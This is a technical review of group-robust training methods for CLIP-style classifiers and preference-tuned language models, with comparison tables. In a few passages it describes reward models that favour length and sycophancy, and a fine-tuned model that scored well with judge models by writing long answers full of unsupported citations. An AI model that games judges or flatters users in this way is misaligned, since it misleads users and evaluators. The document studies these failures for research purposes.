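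Their attribute term for images also suggests that groups of the same class may not have to be close together. As they describe it, the term pushes waterbirds on water away from waterbirds on land, while a contrastive adapter pulls them together. Worst-group accuracy didn't fall, probably because other terms still pulled each class together. A model may be able to represent the background separately as long as its classifier ignores it.

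The evidence beyond Waterbirds is limited. Yang and colleagues left out CelebA because they found CLIP was no less accurate on its images of blond men. On pacifiers, ERM matched their method, with 96.2% worst-group accuracy. On can openers, which CLIP often recognised by the can, their method lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0% with a described attribute and to 72.0% with attribute labels. They suggest that can openers vary too much in shape for the amount of data, and that the openers' metal parts look too much like cans.

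### Work from 2025 and 2026

Contrastive methods are now standard baselines in work on making CLIP more robust. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compares its method with 14 others, including contrastive adapters, Correct-n-Contrast and CFR, which pulls embeddings towards the centre of their class. It also reports group DRO results for CLIP. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) instead uses prompt tuning, which optimises the model's input and keeps its weights frozen. This method trains fewer than 4,096 parameters and uses no group labels for training or validation, while contrastive adapters need them for validation. The table gives worst-group accuracies from the three papers.

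| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 (%) | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 (%) | CelebA, ResNet-50 (%) | CelebA, ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO | 75.1 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Debiased prompt tuning | 81.2 | 86.5 | 90.0 | 88.4 |

The contrastive adapter beats group DRO with the ResNet-50 but does worse than it with the ViT-L/14. Debiased prompt tuning comes within 2.5 points of the contrastive adapter on Waterbirds and equals or beats it on CelebA. The methods were tuned separately in each paper, so small differences mean little, but CLIP can evidently make these gains without a contrastive loss.

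*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which has almost the same title as Goyal and colleagues' paper, applies their idea to adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images that someone has altered slightly to cause mistakes. Fine-tuning CLIP on altered ImageNet images with class names as captions improved neither robustness nor accuracy on unaltered images. Contrastive training on altered web images, paired with their original texts, did improve robustness over earlier methods. The two experiments differed in both images and captions, so we can't tell which mattered. But a class name alone contains much less information than the texts CLIP learned from, and reusing the pretraining loss doesn't restore that information.

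## Do these methods carry over to language models tuned on preferences?

The group DRO objective works with any loss, so researchers have applied it to language models with few changes. The evidence that it helps them is thinner than for image classifiers. It produced gains for the worst group in the main experiment with known groups, but almost none in a later test that used clustering to form the groups. The largest improvements come from reinforcement learning on maths problems, where the groups are levels of difficulty and there is no spurious attribute to remove.

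### Preference tuning and its misleading cues

Preference tuning starts from comparisons in which an annotator (a person or another model) has preferred one answer to a prompt $x$, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score preferred answers higher. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

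Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It compares the language model $\pi$ with a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before preference tuning:

$$r(y) = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad h = \log\frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}, \qquad \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta h}}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the factor by which tuning has changed the probability of answer $y$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as tuning makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO averages this loss over all the comparisons, so it is a form of ERM.

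In preference tuning, the spurious attributes include length, tone and agreement with the user. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a reward model may learn to favour length regardless of quality if longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones. The model can learn to favour agreeableness over truth in the same way. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) had already treated length as a spurious attribute that ERM leaves unobserved.

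Length is easy to label, since a program can count words, but somebody has to judge whether an answer flatters the user. Unlike a water background, length also isn't entirely spurious. A longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete, so a reward model that ignored length altogether could make new mistakes.

Models that act as judges can have similar biases. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, tuned a Llama 3.2 model to answer questions about European financial regulation. Training it directly on good answers gave the highest scores from a panel of three judge models but the lowest on a rule-based check of citations. The model had learned to write longer answers with three times as many citations, most of them unsupported.

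### The group-robust objective

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace DPO's average loss with the loss of the worst group. A group can be a population of annotators, a topic or a source of data. With a set of comparisons $\mathcal{D}_g$ for each group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

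The training algorithm keeps a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group, as Sagawa and colleagues' does, but it draws comparisons at random from the whole dataset instead of drawing every group equally often. Large groups therefore come up more often, and a factor of $N/N_g$ compensates, where $N_g$ is the number of comparisons in the group and $N$ is the total. A comparison with loss $\ell$ multiplies its group's weight by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the model, scaled by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. (The published algorithm leaves the minus sign out of the DPO loss. Taken literally, it would make the preferred answers less likely.)

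For convex losses, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, as in the original group DRO. Their bound also grows with $\sqrt{N/N_{\min}}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $N_{\min}$ is the number in the smallest group. With the number of groups fixed, the same guarantee therefore takes four times as many steps if the smallest group makes up 5% of the data instead of 20%. The guarantee applies to a language model only if training changes just the last layer.

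### When groups disagree

In the Waterbirds dataset, a bird's correct label is the same whatever the background. In preference data, however, annotators from different groups may prefer opposite answers to the same prompt, and minimising the worst group's loss can then have an unwelcome result.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 20% prefer B. Let $m$ be the value of $\beta h$ with A as the preferred answer. The majority's loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and the minority's is $\log(1+e^{m})$. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss at $m = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, where the two losses are 0.22 and 1.61. The worst-group objective has its minimum at $m = 0$, where both losses are 0.69. Tuning on both groups' preferences therefore leaves the model exactly as likely to choose A over B as it was before.

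Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can give each group a different answer. Someone then has to supply the group whenever the model is used, whereas group DRO on images needs no group labels after training.

The majority bias that motivates this work seems to be real. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) compared the opinions tuned models expressed with the spread of opinions in survey data. In its Pakistani data, the divergence between the two was 0.370 for a GPT-2 Large model tuned with DPO, 0.263 for one trained directly on example answers, and 0.187 for the paper's own method, which models the distribution of beliefs within a group.

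Other researchers train separate reward models. *PAFO* (2026) first trains one on everybody's comparisons, which mostly captures the majority's preferences. It then continues training that model on each minority group's data, which requires group labels. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier method that infers the sub-populations instead, learns a reward function for each, and tunes the language model for the worst case among them.

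### The experiment on five countries

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used 572 questions from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. They used 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The prompt named the country, the preferred answer was that country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random.

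They tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, with IPO, a variant of DPO whose loss is $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the target for $h$ is 50, and since $h$ starts at 0, every loss starts at 2,500. This explains why their step size for the weights is so small, at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. With that step size, the first Chinese example multiplies its group's weight by only about 1.01.

Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and the losses of the five groups were closer together. Ramesh and colleagues present these results as plots without a table of values. The two groups that gained weight were the least accurate before preference tuning. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so the method was probably correcting for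 difficulty rather than size, which fixed weights based on group size can't do.

Some of the gain may come from the training schedule. Ramesh and colleagues lowered the learning rate when the validation loss stopped improving, using the worst group's loss for their own method and the average loss for IPO. They didn't try fixed weights on these data. They aimed to match each country's whole distribution of answers, but their accuracy figure measures only whether the model ranks the most popular option above a random one.

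Ramesh and colleagues did compare their robust method with fixed weights on artificial data, with two groups and 300 preference comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, the robust method was slightly better than fixed weights or equal to them. It was clearly better when the groups also differed in difficulty, though in some set-ups the robust version of IPO overfitted and made larger errors on the worst group than ordinary IPO. They acknowledge that their method helps little when groups are balanced and equally difficult. For users who also care about average performance, they propose mixing the average and worst-group objectives, with weights $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, where the $\mu_g$ are fixed and $\chi$ is another setting to tune.

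In an independent trial by Rakhmasari and colleagues, the models tuned with group-robust training and with plain DPO both gave concise answers and had the best citation scores among the fine-tuned models. This supports training on comparisons, but it doesn't show that weighting the groups helps, because plain DPO doesn't weight them.

### Inferred groups, or none

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) tested group weighting without known groups. They clustered the embeddings of prompts and answers from a dataset of emotional texts into six groups, then changed the groups' proportions in the test data. Their full method also shifts each prompt's embedding in the direction that most increases the loss, and it allows for a fraction $\rho$ of wrong preference labels by penalising large margins. The ideal value of the scaled margin $\beta h$ is then $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.9 for $\rho = 0.05$,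 whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The last column covers reworded prompts and altered preferences as well as the change in proportions.

| Method | Original test data (%) | New group proportions (%) | All changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Group weighting only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
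| Margin penalty only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 76.1 |
| Shifted prompt embeddings only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| All three | 85.1 | 81.7 | 79.9 |

Group weighting, which Jian and Yang describe as equivalent to Ramesh and colleagues' method, made almost no difference. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, worst-group accuracy when the group proportions changed was 83.4% with or without it. Shifting the prompt embeddings helped the Qwen model much more, even when only the group proportions had changed.

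Differences of under a point are probably noise. A change in proportions alone shouldn't affect accuracy within any group, yet DPO's worst-group accuracy differs between the first two columns by 1.6 points for Qwen and 2.8 points for Llama. The test may also have been unfavourable to group weighting, because clusters of similar texts may not differ in difficulty or in their misleading cues.

Several methods from 2025 don't use groups, and none of them targets a particular cue such as length. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against the worst change in the mix of prompts within a set distance of the training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* does the same for the whole distribution of prompts, answers and preferences. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects only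 against noise in the preferences, arguing that more data will reduce the other uncertainties but not this noise.

### Reward models that ignore length

The simplest remedies deal with answer length directly. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists three: balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the data, adding a length penalty in training, and building a model that scores quality separately from length. All three need only a word count, but the developer has to know that length is the problem. The paper's own method tries to identify the hidden variables that reflect real preferences and trains the reward model on those.

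IRM would need comparisons from several sources in which length predicts the preferred answer to different degrees. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates the contrast artificially. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute that matters for quality. The rewriting may change length or style as well, so a second set of examples pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie. If $d$ is the difference between their rewards, a natural loss for a tie is

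$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. If one answer has bullet points and the other doesn't, the reward model learns not to reward bullet points in an irrelevant answer. It could still overvalue them in relevant ones, which are the answers that matter in practice. The method needs no group labels, but it depends on the language model picking the right attributes and changing them cleanly.

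*Beyond Reward Hacking* adds a causal penalty to the reward model's training and reports reductions in four kinds of bias, including length bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also targets length and style. As with group labels on images, success against biases that researchers chose in advance is weak evidence that a method works on cues nobody thought to test.

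### Difficulty levels as groups

Reinforcement learning for reasoning replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the same abbreviation, GRPO, as Ramesh and colleagues' method, but here a "group" is several answers to one question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

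In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) add group DRO to this algorithm. They sort maths questions into ten bins by how often at least one of eight recent attempts was right, and update the bins as the model improves. They keep a running average $S_b$ of the loss in each bin $b$ and multiply every advantage in the bin by $\exp(\eta S_b)$, up to a cap. The bins come from the model's own results, so the method needs the correct answer to each question but no group labels.

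A second version keeps the advantages unchanged and varies the number of answers per question, with the average fixed at four. The ideal number is proportional to the square root of the variance of the question's gradient. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, questions in the first get two answers and questions in the second get six, which lowers the overall variance by 20% compared with giving every question four.

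The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen3 model. The first two columns of scores are average accuracies over eight attempts, and the last is the share of questions with at least one correct attempt.

| Model size | Training | MATH 500 (%) | GPQA (%) | Any of eight correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | ordinary | 50.6 | 26.4 | 50.7 |
| 1.7B | weighted bins | 63.2 | 29.3 | 55.7 |
| 1.7B | varied number of answers | 64.0 | 27.7 | 56.1 |
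| 4B | ordinary | 72.1 | 35.5 | 56.3 |
| 4B | weighted bins | 75.8 | 40.9 | 63.7 |
| 4B | varied number of answers | 75.2 | 38.5 | 62.3 |
| 8B | ordinary | 73.5 | 42.3 | 62.0 |
| 8B | weighted bins | 76.2 | 43.8 | 67.6 |
| 8B | varied number of answers | 77.9 | 43.3 | 67.8 |

On images, group DRO usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. Here the averages rise, presumably because training on hard questions doesn't conflict with answering easy ones correctly. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they may all be too high.

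In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with group DRO on groups based on the dataset's own classes, and 39.6% with Panaganti and colleagues' weighting.

However, the method doesn't really optimise for the worst group. If all four answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero, so multiplying by a weight changes nothing. This happens about 66% of the time for a question that the model solves 10% of the time. In one of the paper's illustrations, most of the weight goes to questions that the model solves at least once in 60% to 90% of sets of eight attempts. A single attempt at such a question succeeds roughly 11% to 25% of the time, so these questions are hard but solvable.

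It is also unclear how well the loss measures difficulty. The advantages for each question sum to zero, so before each update the loss, as the paper defines it, is only a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Two other papers use groups to rescale advantages instead of optimising for the worst case. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) uses one standard deviation for questions of similar difficulty, and *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) normalises rewards separately for each cluster of users with similar preferences.

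### Do the gains reach beyond the training groups?

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on new questions from the same five countries they trained on, so their results don't show whether a sixth country would benefit. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* makes the related criticism that they did not test a shift in preferences.

The best evidence of wider gains is the GPQA column above, because GPQA consists of difficult science questions and Panaganti and colleagues trained only on maths. Weighting the bins raised accuracy by 2.9, 5.3 and 1.6 points for the three model sizes, although the smallest model scored close to chance on this four-choice test.

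Jian and Yang compared their full method with DPO on six general benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the best of three settings, accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 75.4% to 79.6%, while the other five scores rose by at most 1.2 points. They didn't test group weighting separately on these benchmarks, but it added little in their main experiment, so the other two parts of the method probably account for the IFEval gain.

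## Which labels does each method need?

Nearly all the methods for repairing a classifier need a class label on every training example. Many don't need group labels in training, but most of these still use group labels on the validation data to choose settings, and they lose much of their worst-group accuracy without those labels. A hundred or so labelled images can be enough for this, but knowing which attribute to label is harder than labelling them.

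### Method by method

The table lists the labels behind each method's main published results. "Every weight" means the whole network.

| Method | Class labels in training | Group or environment labels in training | Group labels in validation | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | no | no | only to compare prompts | nothing |
| ERM | yes | no | optional | every weight |
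| Group DRO | yes | group, on every example | yes | every weight |
| Upweighting by group | yes | group, on every example | yes | every weight |
| IRM | yes | environment, on every example | no, but tuning needs a representative environment | every weight |
| CVaR DRO | yes | no | yes | every weight |
| Learning from Failure | yes | no | yes | every weight of two networks |
| Just Train Twice | yes | no | yes | every weight, twice |
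| Spread Spurious Attribute | yes | group, on part of the validation set | yes | every weight of two networks |
| Deep feature reweighting | yes | group, on a small balanced set | yes | every weight with ERM, then the last layer |
| CROIS | yes | group, on part of the data | yes | every weight with ERM, then the last layer |
| Automatic feature reweighting | yes | no | yes | every weight with ERM, then the last layer |
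| Correct-n-Contrast | yes | no | yes | every weight, after training a first network |
| Contrastive adapter | yes | no | yes | a small network on frozen embeddings |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss | yes | no | no | both of CLIP's encoders |
| Debiased prompt tuning | yes | guessed by CLIP | no | the prompt |

Contrastive adapters need group labels on the validation data, which is easy to overlook because Zhang and Ré emphasise that the method uses none in training. They assume these labels are available for tuning and for choosing the final model. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they also used the labels to decide how the method picks its anchors, so the labels affected training even though the training examples had none.

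The exceptions in that column also have drawbacks. IRM lost almost all of its advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned it without using the test environment. Goyal and colleagues tested fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss mainly on images from new sources, so their results are weak evidence about how well it handles spurious attributes.

### Choosing settings without group labels

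Liu and colleagues tested how much the validation labels matter for Just Train Twice (JTT) and two rival methods, all of which train without group labels. They tuned each method on the validation set twice, once for average accuracy, which needs only class labels, and once for worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average (%) | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group (%) | CelebA, tuned for average (%) | CelebA, tuned for worst group (%) |
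|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without group labels on the validation set, JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, and Learning from Failure loses 34 and 53. JTT is then about as good as ordinary training (ERM), which scored 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA when Sagawa and colleagues trained models to convergence.

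These methods usually lower average accuracy, so choosing settings by average accuracy tends to rule out the ones that help the worst group. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically led to a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and more epochs, conditions in which a large network memorises its rare examples.

Group labels on the training data don't remove the problem. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared ERM, JTT and group DRO with four simple ways of balancing the data. Reweighting draws examples so that every class, or every group, comes up equally often. Subsampling discards examples until all classes, or all groups, are the size of the smallest. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark, running each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy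 averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned for worst group (%) | Tuned for average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | no | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighting by class | no | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Subsampling by class | no | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Reweighting by group | yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling by group | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
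| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

ERM with group labels only on the validation data scores 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for group DRO with group labels only on the training data. On most of these benchmarks the training set is also several times larger than the validation set, so its group labels cost more even though they are less useful. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group information matters most for choosing models and much less for training them.

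Their results also weaken the case for JTT. Their ERM models, when tuned for the worst group, scored 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with the 72.6% and 47.2% reported for ERM in the JTT paper. JTT's average lead over ERM is then only 0.6 points, nearly all of it from CivilComments. Much of the apparent benefit of a robust training method may come from careful tuning with validation group labels.

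### How many labels does this save?

Labelling the validation set still takes much less work than labelling the training set. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on random fractions of the validation set and measured its worst-group accuracy.

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| a fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| a tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| a twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

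JTT kept its accuracy with 119 labelled images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA. (The caption to these results lists CelebA as the dataset where accuracy drops with a twentieth of the validation labels, but the figures show the drop on Waterbirds.) Group DRO needs 4,795 group labels on Waterbirds and 162,770 on CelebA for training alone, about 40 and 164 times as many as JTT. Spread Spurious Attribute also used 993 labels on CelebA, and RoboShot, which corrects CLIP's embeddings without training, has a variant that uses 100.

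The reduction in labels on Waterbirds depends on the validation set having balanced backgrounds. If the sample of 119 images kept the class proportions of the training data, about 14 of them showed waterbirds on land. This group makes up 1.2% of the training set, so finding 14 in similarly skewed data would mean labelling about 1,200 images. If the class labels were already known, checking the backgrounds of about 280 landbirds and 280 waterbirds should find about 14 of each on the less common background. Those 560 labels are 12% of what group DRO needs for training, compared with 2.5% for the 119 images.

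CelebA doesn't have this problem, because its validation set has about the same proportions as its training set. But a sample of 993 faces contains only eight or nine blond men, so one extra mistake changes the measured accuracy for that group by about 12 points. JTT presumably did well anyway because the good and bad settings were far apart, which a user with a new dataset couldn't count on.

None of this reduces the number of class labels. JTT needs the correct hair colour for all 162,770 training faces, as ERM does.

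### Can class labels do the job?

Balancing the classes needs only the labels that training already uses. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, reweighting by class did slightly better than JTT on three of the four benchmarks and slightly worse on CivilComments (67.5% against 67.8%). It also took about half as long per epoch because it trains only one model. Three of the four benchmarks have a rare class that contains the worst group, so correcting the class imbalance also helps that group.

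Another simple option for those with group labels is to subsample the data, keeping equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds this keeps only 224 of the 4,795 images, 56 from each group, and scored 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO. The exception is MultiNLI, where the classes are equal in size and group DRO scored 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for the next best method.

But every score in that comparison relied on group labels on the validation data. Class balancing can replace group labels in training, though it lost 13 points when tuned for average accuracy.

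Choosing settings differently might avoid the loss. In *Change is Hard*, the benchmark study that reported relatively low group DRO scores on Waterbirds, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They found that choosing the model with the best worst-class accuracy (its accuracy on the class it handles worst) was "surprisingly effective" without any group labels on the validation data.

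Worst-class accuracy should be most useful for choosing settings when the group the model fails on makes up a large share of its class. On Waterbirds, half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, so a model that fails on them loses a lot of accuracy on the whole class. The connection is weaker on CelebA, where 94% of blond people are women. Liu and colleagues' ERM model recognised 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women, so its accuracy on the blond class was about 87%. Raising its accuracy on blond men to match that on blond women would add only 2.4 points to the class accuracy. Worst-class accuracy can still point to better settings on CelebA, but mainly because settings that help the model recognise blond hair in general also tend to help it with blond men.

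Worst-class accuracy should be much less useful where no class is rare. In MultiNLI, only 2% to 3% of the entailment and neutral examples contain a negation word, so a model could get all of these wrong and lose at most three points on either class. In a dataset with two classes of equal size and a spurious attribute that matches the class 98% of the time in both, a model that uses only the attribute is right on 98% of each class and wrong on every example in the rare groups. Its worst-class accuracy is 98%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Worst-class accuracy is a reasonable default for someone with no group labels, but a high score doesn't rule out that the model relies on a spurious correlation.

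Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision, the share of examples assigned to a class that belong to it. A model chosen only for its worst-group accuracy may therefore raise more false alarms, which could matter more than worst-group accuracy in some medical uses.

### Group labels guessed by CLIP

A pretrained model might supply the missing labels. CLIP can compare a photograph with "a photo of a water background" and "a photo of a land background", using the same zero-shot rule it uses for classes. Combining the predicted background with the class label gives an estimated group for every image, with almost no extra effort. Debiased prompt tuning uses such estimates in place of group labels.

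Even a low error rate in these guesses can make the labels for rare groups unreliable. Suppose CLIP were right about 95% of the backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set. It would find 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but it would also assign 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water to that group, so half of the guessed group would be wrong. If a model classified 72.6% of waterbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water correctly, its measured accuracy on the guessed group would be about 84%, which would hide half of the gap between the two groups. Even with 99% of the backgrounds right, 16% of the guessed group would be wrong.

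The Waterbirds validation set has equal backgrounds, so with the same 95% accuracy, only 5% of the examples in the guessed group would not belong there. Tests on this benchmark could therefore make guessed validation labels look more reliable than they would be on data where exceptions are naturally rare.

CLIP's guesses save people from looking at thousands of backgrounds, but someone must first choose the background as the attribute to check and write the two prompts. The guesses are also likely to be poor for attributes that web captions rarely mention, such as the faint colour cast of one hospital's microscope.

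### Tuning with two examples from each rare group

The 2026 reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender is a harder test of tuning and guessed labels. Four of its five datasets have only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the spurious attribute usually matches the class in 98% of them. At that rate, each rare group has eight training images and two validation images. Delzer and Bender trained small ResNet-18 networks from random weights, so a pretrained model may do better.

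With two validation images from a group, a model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model whose true accuracy is 60% gets both images right 36% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 90% gets at least one wrong 19% of the time. A long search over settings will almost certainly include some poor models with perfect scores.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with true group labels and with labels Delzer and Bender inferred by clustering heat maps. It covers the datasets where the clusters were good enough to use. They chose the final models by average accuracy over groups, except for counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no group labels.

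| Task and spurious attribute | Before repair (%) | Group DRO, true labels (%) | Group DRO, inferred labels (%) | Deep feature reweighting, true labels (%) | Deep feature reweighting, inferred labels (%) | Counterfactual distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background, both classes skewed | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 88.3 |
| The same task, one class skewed | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 78.0 |
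| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 51.2 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

On the tissue images, inferred labels cut group DRO's score from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the unrepaired model's score. On the smiling faces, they raised it from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though the labels were worse. Delzer and Bender think such swings most likely come from choosing models using two validation images per rare group. If so, most of the single scores in the table are too noisy to rank the methods, although the larger differences between group DRO and counterfactual distillation on the squares are probably real.

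The inferred labels were very accurate only for the simple squares. In the smiling task, clustering put 30 faces into the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. For blond hair with gender as the spurious attribute, Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the cluster boundaries by hand on plots, after many attempts with different settings. They knew which attribute they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could repeat the result.

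### Knowing which attribute to label

Better tools and smaller samples make labelling cheaper, but people still need to know which attribute to label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that JTT requires someone to be aware of the spurious correlations and define the groups accordingly, which may be difficult in real applications.

Two examples from Delzer and Bender's experiments show how an attribute can go unnoticed. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in one version of the dataset all of these images happened to show healthy tissue. In the blond-hair task, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Nobody could measure how the repaired models performed on the corresponding groups, because neither the bars nor the background colours were labelled. A team that tuned its model on gender labels could have reported a good worst-group accuracy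 and missed both problems.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation partly avoids the need to name an attribute. It uses a generative model to alter each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct class has changed too. For example, if the classifier now answers "smiling" only because the watermark is bolder, the expert rejects the change, and the altered image joins the training set with its original label. The expert only has to recognise a smile and needn't have thought of watermarks. The method also uses the share of changes the expert accepts, instead of group labels, to choose its settings.

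This takes many judgements, though. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of every training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. Instead of a person, they used a second model to make the judgements, trained on data with equal groups. Anyone with such data could train the classifier on it directly, so the results show how well the method can work with a good expert, but not how much of the expert's time it would take.

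Another approach is to search for associations before deciding what to label. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do this for models like CLIP when people use them to retrieve images. The method has four steps:

1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, such as photographs of people.
2. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions from each caption, and a clustering step merges those with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television".
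3. The model under test ranks the images by how well they match a query, such as "person".
4. For each description $e$, the software compares its frequency among the top-ranked images with its frequency in the whole collection:

$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

The software reports a description if the 95% confidence interval for $\Delta(e)$, computed by repeatedly resampling the images, excludes zero. The procedure needs no class labels, group labels or fine-tuning.

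A captioning model's mistakes needn't reverse the result. If the captioner mentions $e$ in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected observed difference is $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the true one. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12. This holds if the captioner's error rates are the same among the top-ranked images as in the rest. They could differ if the captioner and the model under test learned similar biases from similar web data.

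Parent and colleagues used AIMv2, another model that links images and text, to search a collection of faces for "person". Captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 points more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection, and captions mentioning smiling were 12.3 points more common. When they repeated the search on a second collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare across several models went in the same direction in both collections. This suggests that most of the associations come from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

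The evidence on Waterbirds is weaker. The method extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from captions of the test images, without labels for the birds or the backgrounds. But nearly every image has water or trees in it, so the frequency of these words doesn't show that a model relies on water or trees to tell the birds apart. The method also can't find an attribute that never appears in the captions, and they could easily omit a hospital's colour cast.

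Parent and colleagues note that their method doesn't assess whether an association is harmful or relevant in context. A search for "waterbird" might favour images whose captions mention water or webbed feet, and a person would have to decide that only the water is spurious.

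## Why do these methods conflict with zero-shot use?

Group DRO, JTT and the other fine-tuning methods remove much of the convenience of zero-shot classification, because the user first has to label examples and do some training. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) object to fine-tuning for this reason in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*. The objection is strong for people whose tasks keep changing, and much weaker for someone with one long-term task. When tasks keep changing, labelling is usually a bigger obstacle than training.

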